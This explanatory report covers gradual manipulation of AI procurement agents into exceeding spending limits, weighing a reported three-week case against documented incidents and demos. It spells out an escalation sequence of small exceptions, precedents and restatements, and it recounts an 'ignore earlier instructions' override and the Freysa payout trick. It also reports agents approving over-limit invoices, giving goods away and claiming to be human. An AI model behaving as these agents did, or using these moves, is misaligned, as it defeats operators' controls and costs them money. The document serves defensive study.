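# Gradual manipulation of AI procurement agents about their authorisation limits

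## How a procurement agent receives and applies a spending limit

A procurement agent is an AI system that runs on a language model and can select suppliers, raise or approve purchase orders, or trigger payments through software tools. The company using it normally sets an authorisation limit, the largest purchase the agent may approve without a human decision. The agent often learns this limit by reading it, so the figure it acts on can differ from the one the company set. An outsider or an employee may be able to cause this deliberately through many small and apparently helpful exchanges. Security writers call this a slow-drift attack, in which the agent's working rules are changed in steps that each look harmless alone. The best-known example, a reported three-week case, comes from a security vendor's web page and has no named victim.

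In a survey of more than 200 technology and procurement leaders and buyers, the consultancy BCG (2026) found that a clear majority of companies still kept a human in control, and 71% named trust in autonomous decisions as a barrier. BCG distinguishes agents that only recommend, agents that do the work but wait for approval of significant decisions, and agents that decide alone within boundaries. Coupa, which sells purchasing software, has an agent that prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks in production. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reports that a human or a separate system must still approve the release of the money.

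The exceptions are mostly low-value purchases. Amazon's software marketplace now lets companies give an agent a budget and choose which purchases go to a person, according to Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*. An executive at the compliance firm Vanta told Shao that he expected agents to make more small, high-volume purchases alone, while humans would stay involved in deals of seven figures and above. A consultant quoted by SAP has seen European customers starting to leave low-value purchases entirely to agents. However, an executive at the software firm Globant told IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* that not many organisations give agents much freedom to act. Nearly all of these people sell the software or advise on it, so their remarks are a better guide to the trend than to the amount of money involved. People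 are also least likely to check small purchases individually, so the spending limit is the main control on them.

### Delegated authority

Organisations solved the same problem with human buyers through delegation, in which someone senior gives an employee the right to commit the organisation's money up to a set amount. Under the US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), contracting officers can bind the government only within their delegated authority. FAR's *1.602-1 Authority* (2026) also requires the appointing authority to give them clear written instructions on their limits, and requires those limits to be readily available to the public, so a supplier can check what an officer may sign.

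The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) sets such limits at several levels. In September 2025, it raised the standard limit from $200,000 to $300,000 and the three levels above it to $400,000, $700,000 and $1.5 million, citing inflation since 2016 (UNDP, 2025). A country office that wants more authority applies to its Regional Chief Procurement Officer, who can now delegate up to $2.5 million.

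Other institutions restrict who may delegate authority, or divide it between roles. The University of Saskatchewan's *Authorization and Approval* (2025) lets a person with signing authority sub-delegate it on terms they choose, but the recipient generally cannot delegate it further. At Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, the right to approve a transaction is separate from the right to commit funds. Only procurement staff with delegated authority can commit funds, which they do by dispatching the purchase order once it has every other approval.

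In each of these arrangements, someone with more authority than the buyer sets the limit, usually in writing. A supplier or a colleague in a hurry cannot raise the limit by telling the buyer that it has gone up.

A spending limit caps the size of a purchase but does little to prevent fraud. The Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Arreola* (2008) concerns Dolores Arreola, a buyer at Los Alamos National Laboratory who could spend up to $100,000 per transaction without supervisory approval. She embezzled $55,489.64 through three fake purchase orders, all within that limit. She was president of an association and first had it activated as a vendor, a step that the laboratory's vendor desk treated as something of a formality. She modelled two of the orders on genuine ones, waived the usual report that the goods had arrived, and arranged to collect the cheques herself. The government argued that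 nobody later in the process questioned the orders because she had used her authority to approve them. The appeals court upheld the finding that she had abused a position of trust.

In the Arreola case, downstream staff treated an approval from the right person, for a permitted amount, as sufficient reason to pay. An agent gets some of that trust when a company connects it to the same systems. The case is not a precedent for a drift attack, because nobody tampered with Arreola's limit.

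### One purchase from request to payment

Suppose an agent has a $10,000 spending limit, and a member of staff asks it to buy ten laptops at $1,200 each, or $12,000 in all.

Before the request arrives, the agent has a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes at the start of the text the model reads. The prompt might describe the agent's job, list its tools and include the limit. The request is then added after the prompt. All the text the model reads when it produces its next output is called its context. The model can draw only on this context and what it learned in training.

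Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans, chooses a tool and acts. A tool is an external function, such as a database query or a payment service. The model writes a structured request to use it, and ordinary software carries out the request. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) breaks a purchase into 18 steps and gives each one a tool. The steps include collecting requirements, sending out a request for quotations, registering a budget code, tabulating quotes, selecting a vendor and placing the main order. The results go back into the model's context, so by the time the agent is ready to order the laptops, it has probably read a good deal of text that suppliers wrote.

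Agents can make mistakes in this loop even without an attacker. In the same experiments, Qwen3.6-35B, working from the raw transcript, executed steps prematurely 49 times over 50 episodes. In one trial episode, an agent repeated finished steps 17 times.

The agent may search the company's policy documents for rules, and the passages it retrieves enter the context too. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) describes an assistant that does this for purchase requisitions, the internal requests that precede an order. The researchers put 11 purchasing rules into ordinary-looking company documents and mixed these with irrelevant documents. The comparison agent received no policy and had to decide from the employee's request and the model's general knowledge.

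After finding a document that states a limit, a procurement agent must check whether that document has the authority to set it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses a supplier-choice task in which a limit can come only from an approved buyer document for that exact purchase and the current revision of its requirements. The decoys include a draft, a superseded revision and a supplier's recommendation. The limit in this task is a number of days, but the same test would suit a sum of money.

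An agent may also get its spending limit from persistent memory, the records it keeps between sessions and reads back later. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates a merchant's business and gives the agent a store of up to 20 notes, which the agent writes, updates and deletes itself. It might note a past settlement price, or a supplier that had tried to deceive it. When the agent reads the store, the notes re-enter its context with everything else. A procurement agent with such a store could also keep a note about its limit.

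The agent then decides how to handle the order. *Think Before You Act* (2026) illustrates the intended outcome with a $45,000 order and a $10,000 threshold. The agent retrieves the relevant rules, reasons that the order is irreversible and over the threshold, suspends it, and sends it to the supply chain manager, who approves it before submission. The laptop order should be handled the same way. In *Flowr* (2026), a design for supermarket chains, a human reviews the purchase orders that an ordering agent drafts from other agents' stock signals and demand forecasts. After the goods arrive, a person or system matches the invoice to the order and releases the payment. Coupa's agent prepares this stage.

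### Three places for the limit

In the $45,000 example, the model makes the comparison in its own reasoning, so the result depends on the figure it is using. The agent's believed limit is the figure it acts on, as shown by what it says and approves. Software outside the model applies an enforced limit, whatever the model says or requests. Suppose the agent in the laptop example has come to act on a limit of $15,000, while the official limit is still $10,000.

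If the limit is stated only in the system prompt, the correct figure is still in the context, but other text has outweighed it or changed how the model reads it. The agent submits the $12,000 order, and it goes through because no other part of the system checks the amount against the limit. Firmer wording might make this mistake rarer, but the same model would still have to interpret that wording.

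An agent that reads its limit from memory or a retrieved policy document can also fail because the stored figure is wrong. It might find $15,000 in an incorrect note or an altered file and apply that limit correctly. Its reasoning would look sound to anyone who read the log. The error can also carry over to later sessions that use the same record.

When the limit is set in purchasing or payment software, the agent makes the same mistake and requests the $12,000 order, but the software compares the amount with the $10,000 limit and either refuses the order or sends it to a person. This is the only one of the three versions of the laptop order in which the mistake does not lead to a purchase. Such rules are a standard feature of business systems. IFS's *Purchase Authorization* describes rules that control which requisitions and orders need authorisation before they can continue. Microsoft's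 *Use purchasing policies* covers signing limits that enforce an organisation's spending and approval limits. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* mentions spending limits and merchant restrictions for agents with corporate cards.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested separately whether agents retrieve a policy and whether they follow it, though in customer support rather than purchasing. It gave agents a company procedure for handling a service outage, with no software enforcing the order of the steps. The agents retrieved the current policy in at least 29 of 30 trials in the reported comparisons. Whether they followed it still depended on the model, so retrieving a policy is evidently easier for agents than following it.

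An enforced limit has weaknesses too. It can test only the details it receives, and it holds only while neither the agent nor the requester can edit the rule. Los Alamos had a limit of this kind in its register of active vendors, but the vendor desk lifted the restriction when a buyer asked. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer at SHI, told IT Brew that people widen an agent's permissions to solve a specific problem and then forget to narrow them again. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that uses an outdated vendor record and places a valid-looking order with a non-approved supplier. It classes approval thresholds among the rules that software can enforce while the agent runs, and recommends recording who approved each exception and when. Designing authorisation checks, the fixed programs that allow or refuse each tool call, is largely a matter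 of fixing such weaknesses.

### Who can put text before the agent

To change the spending limit an agent believes it has, an attacker has to get text into the agent's context. Purchasing involves a lot of correspondence, so many people can do this as part of their normal work.

| Who | Usual route into the context | Authority over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Quotes, invoices, emails, catalogue pages | None |
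| Staff raising requests | The request and the reasons for it | None |
| Ticket submitters | Questions and comments in a helpdesk or supplier portal | None |
| Other agents | Forecasts, summaries, negotiation messages | None, unless the organisation has delegated it |
| Insiders with write access | Policy files, stored notes, the system prompt | Usually none |
| The officer who sets the limit | A formal written change | Full, within that officer's own delegation |

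Insiders are a difficult case because an administrator may be allowed to edit the file that contains the spending limit but not to decide what the limit is. A model that reads the file cannot tell from the figure alone whether someone with the authority to set the limit approved an edit.

Suppliers have the most ordinary access to the agent. In *E-Commerce Bench*, a single chat tool carries routine mail, supplier offers and fraudulent pitches, and it is also the only tool that can create a purchase order, so the agent cannot stop reading what suppliers send. Other companies' agents are another source of messages. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already run AI negotiators whose terms are binding, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). The same article describes an MIT-led research competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents,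 in which one high performer tricked its counterparts into revealing their private negotiating positions, though it obtained information rather than a higher spending limit.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The trick in the MIT study was prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an unauthorised source as an instruction. An attacker can do this directly, by writing to the system, or indirectly, by planting the text in something the system will later read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's software will score. He argues that the weakness lies in how language models work. A database can keep commands and data apart, so it never executes a customer's name as a command, but a language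 model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. It has no built-in boundary between the operator's instructions and a supplier's email. Developers can mark the email as data and train the model to give it less weight, but this only makes an attack harder and doesn't rule it out.

He prefers to see the model as a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone induces to misuse its rights. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file but the compiler did, and the billing information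 was lost.

Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, a single object that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the output.

A procurement agent is in much the same position. The company has given it the right to place orders, which the supplier lacks, and it receives the company's instructions and the supplier's words in the same context. David C thinks the comparison has a limit, because engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable" and some risk always remains. He therefore recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. He also passes on a principle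 from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a supplier's email would then have no authority over the spending limit, because the supplier has none.

A slow-drift attack is a less obvious case of prompt injection than the CV, since no single message need look like a command. It still counts as one if the agent ends up treating an unauthorised person's account of its limit as the limit. Donald Kossmann, chief technology officer of the payments firm Chargebacks911, warned in Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* that this general kind of manipulation happens upstream, in the agent's decision logic, while the transaction still appears authorised and compliant. The laptop order would be hard to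 spot because an agent acting on a $15,000 limit would log a $12,000 order as a routine purchase.

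## The reported three-week case and the incidents that can be checked

The best-known account of a slow-drift attack on a spending limit is three sentences long and appears in *Top Agentic AI Security Threats in Late 2026*, a web page by Stellar Cyber, which sells security software. According to Stellar Cyber, an attacker spent three weeks sending a manufacturer's procurement agent seemingly helpful "clarifications" about purchase authorisation limits. By the end, the agent acted as though no purchase below $500,000 needed a person's approval. The attacker then submitted ten fake orders worth $5 million in total.

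Stellar Cyber calls this a real-world example from 2026. It names no victim, investigator or source, and gives no date beyond the year. It also omits the official limit before the three weeks began, the number of messages, whether the sender was a supplier or an employee, and where the agent stored the altered limit between sessions. The account ends with the orders, so it is unclear whether the manufacturer paid for any of them. The $5 million is the value of the orders and may not be the amount lost.

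The limit the agent believed it had is also very high for an agent working alone, and well above UNDP's standard $300,000. For ten orders of nearly $500,000 each to go through, the manufacturer's purchasing software must have either had no lower limit of its own or accepted the agent's approval in place of a person's. Staff at Los Alamos accepted Dolores Arreola's approval in a similar way, for far smaller sums.

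### Checking the figures and the dates

Ten orders of under $500,000 each would total slightly less than the reported $5 million. Rounding could explain the difference, since ten orders of $499,000 come to $4.99 million. The mismatch doesn't show that the story is false, but the total looks as though somebody multiplied the limit by ten, because real orders would rarely add up so evenly.

The dates are a bigger problem. A copy of the page stored on 11 August 2026 cites work by five organisations from October, November and December of that year, after the copy was stored. The most likely explanation is that Stellar Cyber wrote the page at the end of 2025 and later moved the dates forward a year. Unit 42 published its research on agent memory in October 2025, and Rotalabs, which also writes about agent security, dates a simulation by the firm Galileo AI to December 2025. Stellar Cyber dates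 both exactly a year later.

Other evidence supports this dating. Stellar Cyber's list of recommended steps includes one to finish by the first quarter of 2026, which suits a reader in late 2025. The index page that links to the article, Stellar Cyber's *Agentic AI* (2025), was published on 11 December 2025, and the article's record number in the same publishing system is only 20 higher. By 2 April 2026, the company's short cross-post, *Top Agentic AI Security Threats*, already described late 2026 as the present.

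If this explanation is right, the "example from 2026" probably began as an example from 2025, but no earlier copy with the original dates has surfaced. A one-year shift would not explain every error. Stellar Cyber dates the deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup to September 2026, but it took place in early 2024.

There is no known independent report of the three-week case. Stellar Cyber leaves this $5 million fraud out of the part of its page that lists real-world breaches, which is odd because the list includes a smaller fraud at another unnamed manufacturer. That manufacturer supposedly deployed a procurement system in the second quarter of 2026 and lost control of it by the third. In this account, attackers compromised a separate agent that validated suppliers, through the company that provided the AI model. The system then approved $3.2 million in orders from shell companies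 before falling inventory counts revealed the fraud. Even if someone confirmed this account, it would not be a second example of gradual manipulation, because the procurement agent acted on false supplier approvals rather than a changed understanding of its limit.

### The research behind the account

Just before describing the three-week case, Stellar Cyber cites Unit 42 for the claim that agents with long conversation histories are significantly more vulnerable to manipulation. It adds that an agent that has discussed policies for 50 exchanges might accept a 51st that contradicts them, especially if the sender presents it as a policy update. This would strongly support the three-week case if Unit 42 had tested it.

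The closest match is Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, which shows that one malicious web page can plant lasting instructions in a travel chatbot's memory. The demonstration involved no long conversation about policy and no spending limit. Unit 42 published another possible match the same month, *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025), the Japanese edition of an article on session smuggling. This is a different attack, in which one agent slips instructions into its exchange with another.

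Stellar Cyber also credits the security firm Lakera with demonstrating false memories in production systems. It says the corrupted agent defended its false beliefs about security policies and suppliers when people questioned it. The likely source is a post in which Lakera explains memory poisoning and what it calls long-horizon goal hijacks, where attackers subtly reframe an agent's objectives until it works towards theirs. A slow change to a spending limit would fit that description. However, the post opens an explanatory series that draws on research and real-world analogues, so it supports the idea better than it supports the claim about production systems.

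This research makes it credible that a false statement could survive in an agent's memory, but it does not show that three weeks of clarifications can raise a spending limit to $500,000. Unless a victim, an investigator or records turn up, the three-week case is best treated as an illustration of how such an attack might go, not as evidence that one has happened or of how long one takes and what it costs.

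Several actual incidents are much better documented than the three-week case, but none of them combines slow persuasion, a spending limit and a loss to someone who had not agreed to take part. Demonstrations, such as one with an invoice agent at the AI Agent Security Summit, are closer to the subject but had no victims.

### Project Vend

The nearest parallel to the reported case is a small shop in the San Francisco lunchroom of the AI company Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put an agent nicknamed Claudius in charge of selling snacks and other goods there. Anthropic describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius, which ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, could search the web for products, email wholesalers and ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves. It also kept notes and talked to customers over Slack,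 a workplace chat service. According to The Decoder, it had full control over what to sell and at what price.

Claudius did have a loose limit on its orders. The system prompt, which Willison quotes in part in *Project Vend*, gave the approximate capacity of the machine and the inventory, about 30 of each product. It included an instruction not to order "excessively" more, which left Claudius to decide what counted as excessive. It also included a warning that Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

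The customers were Anthropic employees, and many of them tried to get a bargain. They persuaded Claudius to hand out discount codes, which other customers then used to lower prices it had already quoted. Claudius also gave some items away. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days. In its report on the project's second phase, Anthropic says that employees had goaded the agent into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and that the shop lost money over time.

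Small concessions accumulated over about a month. A single discount would have done little harm, but each one gave the next customer a precedent to cite. This was probably unplanned, because many people were asking for their own reasons. Claudius accepted a correction in conversation but was offering discount codes again a few days later, which is perhaps the most useful detail for anyone running a procurement agent.

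The parallel is weaker on authority. The staff were mostly asking for better prices, and a shopkeeper is allowed to give discounts. They only needed to persuade Claudius to use its existing powers badly, much as a supplier might talk a human buyer into a poor deal within the buyer's limit. They did not need to convince it that its powers had grown. The money was Anthropic's, and the company had set up the shop partly to see what would go wrong.

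Claudius also made errors that had little to do with bargaining, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. An agent's description of itself can evidently change during a long deployment without an attacker trying to change it, which would make a deliberate slow-drift attack harder to recognise.

### The newspaper trial

In late 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* let a version of the same agent run a vending machine in its newsroom, where reporters tried to make the agent fail. Their attempts came closer to an attack on the agent's authority, because several of them changed what it treated as true about its situation or rules.

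One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. The agent then announced a period of free goods. This is the best-documented case here of one person slowly shifting an agent's working assumptions. The reporter never needed to establish a right to set prices, because giving things away was consistent with the role the agent had adopted.

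A colleague used a quicker method, telling the agent that it was breaking a company rule and had to stop charging. The agent set its prices to zero, although this reporter had no authority over the shop and the agent could not check whether the rule existed. A false clarification of a spending limit would exploit the same weakness.

The agent also made bad purchases. The software company remio reports that the agent ordered a PlayStation 5 after someone persuaded it that the console would help with marketing, and live fish on the reasoning that a mascot would be good for business. remio puts the total cost at over $1,000 within weeks. The loss was real but small, and the newspaper had agreed to the trial knowing that its staff would test the machine.

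The operators then added a second agent as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. A reporter responded with forged company documents, including minutes of a board meeting at which the directors had supposedly suspended the chief executive's approval powers. Both agents eventually accepted the documents, and the goods became free again. This is the newsroom episode most like a change to an authorisation limit, because the forgery dealt directly with who could approve what, but it happened faster than the Soviet story. The second agent added little independent checking because it was also a language model reading documents that the reporter had supplied.

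### Meta's support assistant and the hidden web instructions

*How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, an article from the Swiss university EPFL, reports that Meta admitted in June 2026 that attackers had tricked its AI support assistant into giving them access to real users' Instagram accounts. The attackers used simple social engineering, deceiving the assistant through what they told it, without any malicious code.

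The assistant was a confused deputy because it could grant the attackers access to accounts they had no right to. The incident involved control of an account, not a spending limit, and EPFL mentions no financial loss. EPFL also doesn't say how many messages the attackers needed, so they may have built up to the request over a long exchange or simply made it. The incident is therefore good evidence that persuasion works on a deployed assistant, but very weak evidence about slow drift.

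OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, describes two active campaigns against agents that can make payments. Unlike the three-week case, these have a named investigator, the security research team Zscaler ThreatLabz. The attackers hid instructions in malicious websites, and agents that read them made unauthorised payments and treated fake sites as legitimate. The entry's AI-generated summary reports financial losses. The attackers used ordinary indirect prompt injection, which did not require them to manipulate the agents gradually or change what the agents treated as their limits.

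### The Freysa game

Freysa, a public game from November 2024, is older and more artificial, but it clearly shows what a clarification can do. An AI agent controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and was instructed never to give it away. Anyone could pay to send the agent a message, and whoever persuaded it to release the money could keep it. The price of a message rose as the game went on, and most of each fee went into the pot. After 481 failed attempts, the 482nd won about $47,000.

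The winner claimed to be opening a new session in which the earlier instructions no longer applied, rather than arguing that the rule was wrong or asking for an exception. The winner then told the agent, falsely, that its function for sending money was for receiving it, and offered a small contribution to the pot. To accept the contribution, the agent called the function and paid out everything it had.

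In effect, the winner left the ban on giving money away in place but changed what the agent treated as doing so. A procurement agent could fail similarly if someone convinced it that a certain kind of order did not count towards its limit, even if it still quoted that limit correctly.

But the winner did this in a single message. Any gradual change was in the players' learning, since they could see earlier attempts and work out what had failed. The game suggests that a false explanation can sometimes defeat even an absolute prohibition at once, so it is unclear what an attacker would gain by spending three weeks on it. The rules also provided for the loss, since the players had funded most of the pot and the organisers had promised it to the winner. The agent ran on a model from 2024, so its failure is a poor guide to how often a current model would accept the same explanation.

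## How repeated clarifications change an agent's view of its limit

The winner of the Freysa game needed one false explanation that would work at once. Someone who can hold a long conversation with a procurement agent can ask questions first, learn from each refusal, and build on whatever the agent has already accepted. Their main tool is the clarification, a message that claims to explain or interpret a rule but in effect changes it.

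### The moves in a long conversation

Suppose a supplier's sales representative wants the agent with the $10,000 limit to approve larger orders without involving a person. The sequence below combines moves that mostly appear separately in the documented cases, and its later stages are partly inference.

The representative begins by learning the agent's limit. An agent that refuses an order usually explains why, because an honest customer would want to know. Even without an explanation, an approval at $9,900 and a refusal at $10,400 would place the limit within a $500 range, so keeping the figure secret would protect little. Discovering the agent's other goals, such as paying quickly or keeping suppliers happy, is often more useful, since those goals can compete with the limit.

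A limit written in one sentence also leaves some cases unclear, such as whether the $10,000 includes tax and delivery, or whether a renewal counts as a new purchase. The company may never have decided, so the agent has to interpret the rule, and the representative can suggest an interpretation that doesn't contradict the system prompt. As in the Freysa game, this changes the meaning of the rule without removing it.

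The supplier can then use the ambiguity to justify a small exception. Suppose the goods cost $9,800 and delivery adds $600, bringing the order to $10,400. Many human buyers would approve that. The supplier gains almost nothing from the extra $400, but the transcript now contains an approval above the limit.

The representative then uses that approval as a precedent for the next request. An order for $10,900 is $900 over the limit but only $500 more than the agent has already accepted, so the representative compares it with the last order and doesn't mention the limit. If each order is 5% larger than the one before, the fifteenth is more than double the original limit.

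After a series of exceptions, the agent could still treat each new one as unusual, so the representative has it restate the rule in its new form, for example in a summary of how it handles such orders. The summary replaces several awkward exceptions with one general statement. It is also in the agent's own words, so a later reader, whether a person or the model itself, may trust it more than the same statement from a supplier. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, it is likely to store the summary.

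After that, the representative treats the higher limit as settled policy and mentions it only in passing, in messages about other questions. An explicit claim that the limit has changed is more likely than a passing reference to prompt the agent to check the system prompt. Some attackers may add a forged receipt to suggest that the change has already been verified. The attack succeeds only when the agent approves an order based on the higher limit, because an agent can agree with a statement in conversation and still refuse the purchase.

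A reviewer who read these messages one at a time would see a question, a plausible reading of a vague rule, a $400 exception and a request for a summary. The reviewer would notice the change only by comparing the agent's latest decision with the official limit.

### Howe's invoice agent

In *Agentic Threats* (2025), Allie Howe, head of the firm Growth Cyber, tried several of these moves on an invoice agent with a $20,000 limit. Her slides come from an AI Agent Security Summit, probably the one in San Francisco on 8 October 2025 that another speaker mentions in *Make Real Progress In Security From AI* (2025).

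She first submitted an invoice that was $1,000 over the limit, and the agent refused it. She argued that the matter was urgent and the agent should reconsider, but it refused again. She then asked how it made its decisions and learned that it was also supposed to process invoices quickly, a goal unrelated to the limit. When she appealed to that goal, the agent approved the invoice.

Her next invoice was $1,500 over the limit. The agent refused this one too, but approved it after she reminded it of the previous approval and said the new invoice was equally urgent. Howe concluded that she could repeat this indefinitely.

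The agent's refusal of the second invoice shows how far the change had gone. The agent would have had less reason to refuse $21,500 if the first approval had raised its believed limit to $21,000, and no reason if the approval had removed the limit. It apparently went back to $20,000 and approved the second invoice only when someone mentioned the precedent. Howe had obtained two exceptions, a weaker result than a new rule. She also did not have the agent restate its limit or treat a higher one as policy, so the demonstration supports the first half of the sequence much better than the second.

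Howe classes the first approval mainly as a system prompt leak followed by goal manipulation, and says calling it prompt injection is a bit of a stretch. She describes the second approval as memory poisoning. However, the agent had approved the earlier invoice only moments before, so that approval may simply have been in the same conversation.

Howe does not name the model in her slides. She told the hosts of Mastra's *Agent Memory, LongMemEval, Goal Manipulation, Memory Poisoning, and all the AI News* (2025) that an earlier build ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The summit build may or may not have used the same model. AI Tinkerers' *kevin malone*, a hackathon entry by a team that tried to make the agent keep to its $20,000 rule under pressure, gives the GitHub address of her code. Howe reports one successful run but not the number of failed attempts, so there is no success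 rate to compare with other systems.

The July broadcast is useful because it includes the failed attempts. Howe had used Mastra's software framework for building agents to make a version that was supposed to ask a person about anything above $30,000. She planned to raise the amounts gradually, so that the agent would approve something around $30,000, then $40,000, and eventually accept an invoice for $400,000 because it resembled the previous ones. She had already tried several ways of doing this, and none had worked.

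The agent also resisted at first on air. It refused an invoice despite a plea about stress and deadlines, and refused again when told to override its decision. Its instructions required it to ask a person, but it did not. Howe suspected this was because it had also been told to work quickly, and refusing immediately was faster than waiting for a reply. The goal of working quickly was apparently making this build stricter, though she later used the same goal to get an approval.

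A viewer then suggested the best-known form of prompt injection, which tells a model to ignore its earlier instructions and take on a new role. Howe had not tried it because she assumed developers had trained their models to resist it, but the agent approved the invoice. In a new chat, the group moved on to what was apparently the $400,000 invoice. The agent refused until they falsely told it that payment was due the next day. That statement did not concern the limit, but it made the instruction about speed relevant.

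The agent refused when the group opened another chat and tried to rely on what had happened before, although Mastra's memory feature could search earlier chats. One of the hosts called the successful attempt context poisoning, since the effect seemed to depend on text in the current conversation. Howe also thought the tool for recording approvals in the database was faulty, so the approvals may have existed only in the chat.

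On this evidence, a crude override worked where a gradual one had failed, at least against a small model from 2024. Both builds had instructions that made the attack easier. The July prompt told the agent to put speed ahead of a correct decision and to approve invoices similar to ones it had approved before. If the summit build kept the second instruction, the agent was partly following its instructions when it accepted the precedent. The hosts and Howe discussed this problem and wanted a prompt that a reasonable developer might write. A company could well tell an agent to be fast and consistent, but the demonstration can't show how an agent without those instructions would behave.

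### FinBot

Howe based her agent on FinBot, a training exercise from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. According to OWASP's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application*, she and Helen Oakley created FinBot. In a capture-the-flag exercise, players earn a token, or flag, by exploiting a weakness that the organisers left in a system. The original FinBot focused on goal manipulation, in which a player changes what an agent is trying to achieve.

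Praxen's *FinBot Analysis Report* (2026), an automated audit of the code, shows how the exercise makes this possible. FinBot handles invoices for an invented company, CineFlow Productions, and runs on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. Its system prompt makes business continuity the first priority, ahead of flagging fraud. An administrative page, which requires no login, lets anyone add goals to the prompt under a heading that gives them priority over anything they conflict with. Suppliers' descriptions of their invoices enter the same context. A filter flags suspicious phrases in these descriptions but does not stop the invoice.

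The function that approves an invoice also marks it as paid, and it does not compare the amount with the threshold for human review. Praxen checked 15 rules that the agent was supposed to follow and found that the code did not enforce ten of them and only partly enforced four. The audit should be read with some care, because its claim that FinBot's default speed setting of 0.7 pushes the agent towards fast approvals does not match the prompt it quotes, which applies that instruction only above 0.7. The missing amount check is more important, because nothing later in the process will correct the model if it comes to believe that an invoice needs no review.

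FinBot's developers left these weaknesses in deliberately, as they note in a code comment. Capturing the flag therefore shows that the attack is possible in a system designed to allow it, but does not show how many companies run agents like this. Adding a goal through the administrative page is also much faster than persuading the agent over a long conversation.

The newer version, described in OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026), is closer to a real purchasing department. Several agents register suppliers, look for fraud, process invoices and handle communications. Data from a malicious supplier can reach the administrative agents and cross into other customers' accounts through shared context. In a system like this, someone could give the agent that registers suppliers a false account of the limit, which that agent could then pass on to the agent that approves payments.

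### Why the conversation can outweigh the rule

A human buyer who hears that their authorisation limit has gone up can ask whether this is true and, separately, whether the person saying so has the right to change it. A language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and other text, so it can fail to separate these questions. It can then treat a detailed and plausible statement from a supplier as an instruction.

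Developers try to prevent this by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank text from documents and tools. This training should help most when a message openly conflicts with the system prompt, and Howe's agent held its limit when she simply argued with it. A clarification is harder to rank because it seems to accept the operator's rule and only explain what it means, so a model could follow the hierarchy perfectly and still apply the wrong interpretation.

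The speed goal that Howe used and the limit both came from the operator, so the agent could not have chosen between them by ranking instructions by source. An operator can resolve this conflict by stating that the limit takes priority over speed, although this would not remove the ambiguities in the limit itself.

A long conversation may also weaken the rule through instruction drift, a model's tendency to follow its early instructions less closely as a conversation goes on. A 500-word system prompt makes up a tenth of a 5,000-word context but only a hundredth of a 50,000-word one. A model can still use the first line of a long context, so the rule's share of the text only roughly indicates its influence. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2024 in which models did much worse over several turns than in a single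 exchange. Those results are out of date for current models, and they concern general performance, which can fall without the model losing track of a specific figure.

Models may also tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. Psychologists call a similar pattern in people the foot-in-the-door effect, in which someone who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. This is usually explained by how people see themselves, but a model could show a similar pattern without having a self-image. A model writes each reply as a continuation of the transcript, and a transcript that already contains two approvals above the limit makes a third more likely. Training can strengthen this tendency when it rewards answers that people like, since people often like to hear that they are right. Howe's second invoice fits this explanation, but an instruction to follow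 past approvals would explain it just as well.

### Tests of belief change in long contexts

Geng and colleagues tested the broader idea that a model's answers and actions change as text accumulates in its context. They asked each model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the question again. They recorded the model's stated belief and, separately, which action it chose when a task offered options that implied different positions. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which position each action reflected.

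In some tasks, a second model tried to change the first one's mind. The two either debated a question or held a ten-round conversation in which the second model used a set persuasion technique, such as offering relevant facts or encouraging empathy. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, and each pair of models went through them three times. In the other tasks, with no one arguing against it, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or did its own research on them, and then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

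The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's position changed. The first figure in each cell is for what it said and the second is for what it did.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 |
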